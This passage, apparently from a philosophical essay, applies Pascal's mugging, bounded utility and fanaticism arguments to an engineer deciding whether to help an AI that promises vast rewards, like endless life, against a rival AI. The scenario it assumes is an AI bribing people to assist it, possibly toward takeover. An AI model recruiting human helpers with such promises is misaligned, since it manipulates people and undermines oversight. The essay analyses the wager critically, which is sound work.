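If an AI could give the engineer a vast reward, another AI could presumably inflict an equally vast loss. Suppose each is worth *V* units. Helping A has a 0.015 chance of bringing the reward. B has a 0.3 chance of winning. Suppose that if it wins, there is a 0.05 chance that it inflicts the vast loss on A's helpers, on top of the usual loss of 50. The chance of the vast loss is then 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, the same as the chance of the reward. The two cancel, and helping A loses 31 units on average, however large *V* is.

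The possible gain and loss cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal. If *V* is a million and the chance of the loss is 0.014, helping gains 969. If the chance is 0.016, helping loses 1,031. The decision depends on differences of a thousandth between probabilities that the engineer can barely guess, and the larger the stakes, the smaller the differences that matter. If the stakes are infinite, the sum is undefined, as it was for rival gods.

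Hájek and Jackson describe similar complications for the mugging. The mugger might use magic to harm people who hand over their wallets, and some philosophers imagine a second mugger who rewards people for refusing the first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that the promise itself breaks the tie, because people keep their word more often than chance. Another objected that we can't assume someone with such an obvious motive to lie is honest. An AI that needs the engineer's help also has that motive to lie.

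Bartha also has a proposal for endless punishments. It measures every outcome against the worst one and assumes that, compared with hell, ordinary life and paradise are about equally good, since nobody would risk hell to get from one to the other. An engineer with these preferences would ignore the endless reward and choose the act with the lower chance of endless punishment. The engineer would therefore refuse if only B punished people this way, and help if only A did.

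### How much can a reward be worth to one person?

The vast reward may also be worth less than its length suggests. Hájek considers a "saturation point" beyond which a larger reward makes no perceptible difference to the recipient. This is plausible for money, and a finite being may be unable to appreciate an infinite reward. A utility function with such a limit is called bounded. If no reward could be worth more than 2,000 units to the engineer, a 0.015 chance of payment would be worth at most 30 units. That is less than the expected losses of 31, so no offer would be good enough.

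Caring less about the distant future can also set a limit. If the first year of endless life is worth 5 units and each later year counts for 1% less than the one before, the total is 5/0.01 = 500 units. A 0.015 chance of that is worth 7.5 units, far below the expected losses. If each year counts for only 0.1% less, the total is 5,000 units and helping again has an expected gain of 44 units. The limit therefore has to be fairly low to give the engineer a reason to refuse the bet. Bostrom's Pascal has no such limit, because he values every happy day equally, however late it comes.

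Bounded utility has a drawback, though. Suppose the engineer is certain to live one more year and is offered a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the length of the remaining life by ten but reduces the chance of getting it by 1%. The first swap offers a 99% chance of ten years. It looks like an excellent deal, and so does each later swap. But after a thousand swaps, the engineer has only about one chance in 23,000 of living at all, in exchange for an unimaginably long life.

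An engineer with bounded utility must at some point refuse to give up 1% of their chances for ten times as much life. An engineer who accepts every swap ends up with a bet like the one Pascal made with the mugger. The remaining option is to prefer each bet to the one before but still prefer the first to the last. According to Hájek and Jackson, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that nobody can avoid all three results.

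*Summary*, Francis's plain-language account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, illustrates the two extremes. It would be too timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

Some philosophers conclude that people should follow expected value even when the chances are tiny. Opponents and some defenders call this view fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it has even stranger results. People who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their ranking of two options depend on distant events that neither option affects, including events in ancient Egypt.

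Wilkinson's paper is about moral value, which makes it less useful to a selfish engineer. Saving a thousand times as many lives is plausibly a thousand times as good, because each life is a different person's. Living a thousand times as long is less obviously a thousand times as good for one person. But the series of swaps concerned a single life, so the engineer can't use this distinction to avoid the whole problem.

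### Ordinary and Pascalian bets

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Pascal's mugging* says that people sometimes use the term for any high-stakes case, when it should also require a very small probability. The difference matters for the wager because a very small chance of a huge reward can have the same expected gain as a good chance of a smaller one.

| Bet | Chance of payment | Reward | Expected losses | Expected gain |
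|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.6 | 100 | 16 | 44 |
| Long shot | 0.015 | 5,000 | 31 | 44 |
| Pascalian | One in a billion | 75 billion | 31 | 44 |

At 5 units a year, the reward in the last row is 15 billion years of life, which is longer than the universe has existed.

The modest bet is vulnerable to everyday doubts, such as those about rivals and broken promises. Limits on utility don't affect it, because its reward of 100 units is only half the size of the loss from a conviction, and a chance of 0.6 is far too large to ignore.

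Evidence that the AI is ten times less likely to give the reward makes no lasting difference to the Pascalian bet, since the bet's defender can multiply the reward by ten. But if the chance of reward is one in a billion and no reward can be worth more than a million units, the bet is worth at most a thousandth of a unit before subtracting any losses. The possibility of equally vast losses is just as damaging, because the chance of a comparable punishment could easily be greater than the chance of the reward.

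The engineer could also treat a one-in-a-billion chance as zero. Hájek and Jackson report that the philosopher Nicholas Smith has proposed a rule of this kind. They also report an objection that people who follow such a rule can be led through a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. In another of their examples, a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of people if someone hands over a wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable even though snow there is extremely unlikely, so a small chance alone can't be what makes the mugging absurd. One difference is that weather records give some grounds for estimating the chance of snow, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word.

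The long shot falls between the two. A chance of one in 67 is too large to round down to zero, so anyone rejecting this bet has to argue that a thousand extra years are worth less than 5,000 units, or that an AI is less likely to grant them than to give a smaller reward. The problem with coin tosses doesn't arise for any of the three bets, because all their rewards are finite.

Anyone who accepts Pascalian reasoning must apply it to the modest bet too. A one-in-a-billion chance that helping leads to a loss of 75 billion units would turn the modest bet's expected gain of 44 units into an expected loss of 31. Defenders of the modest bet therefore have their own reason to reject Pascalian reasoning, but if they do, they can't appeal to an enormous prize when the odds look poor. They also can't use estimates such as Christiano's "coin flip" to show that the prize is likely, because that estimate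 is about whether AI takes over, not whether it would give anyone billions of years of life.
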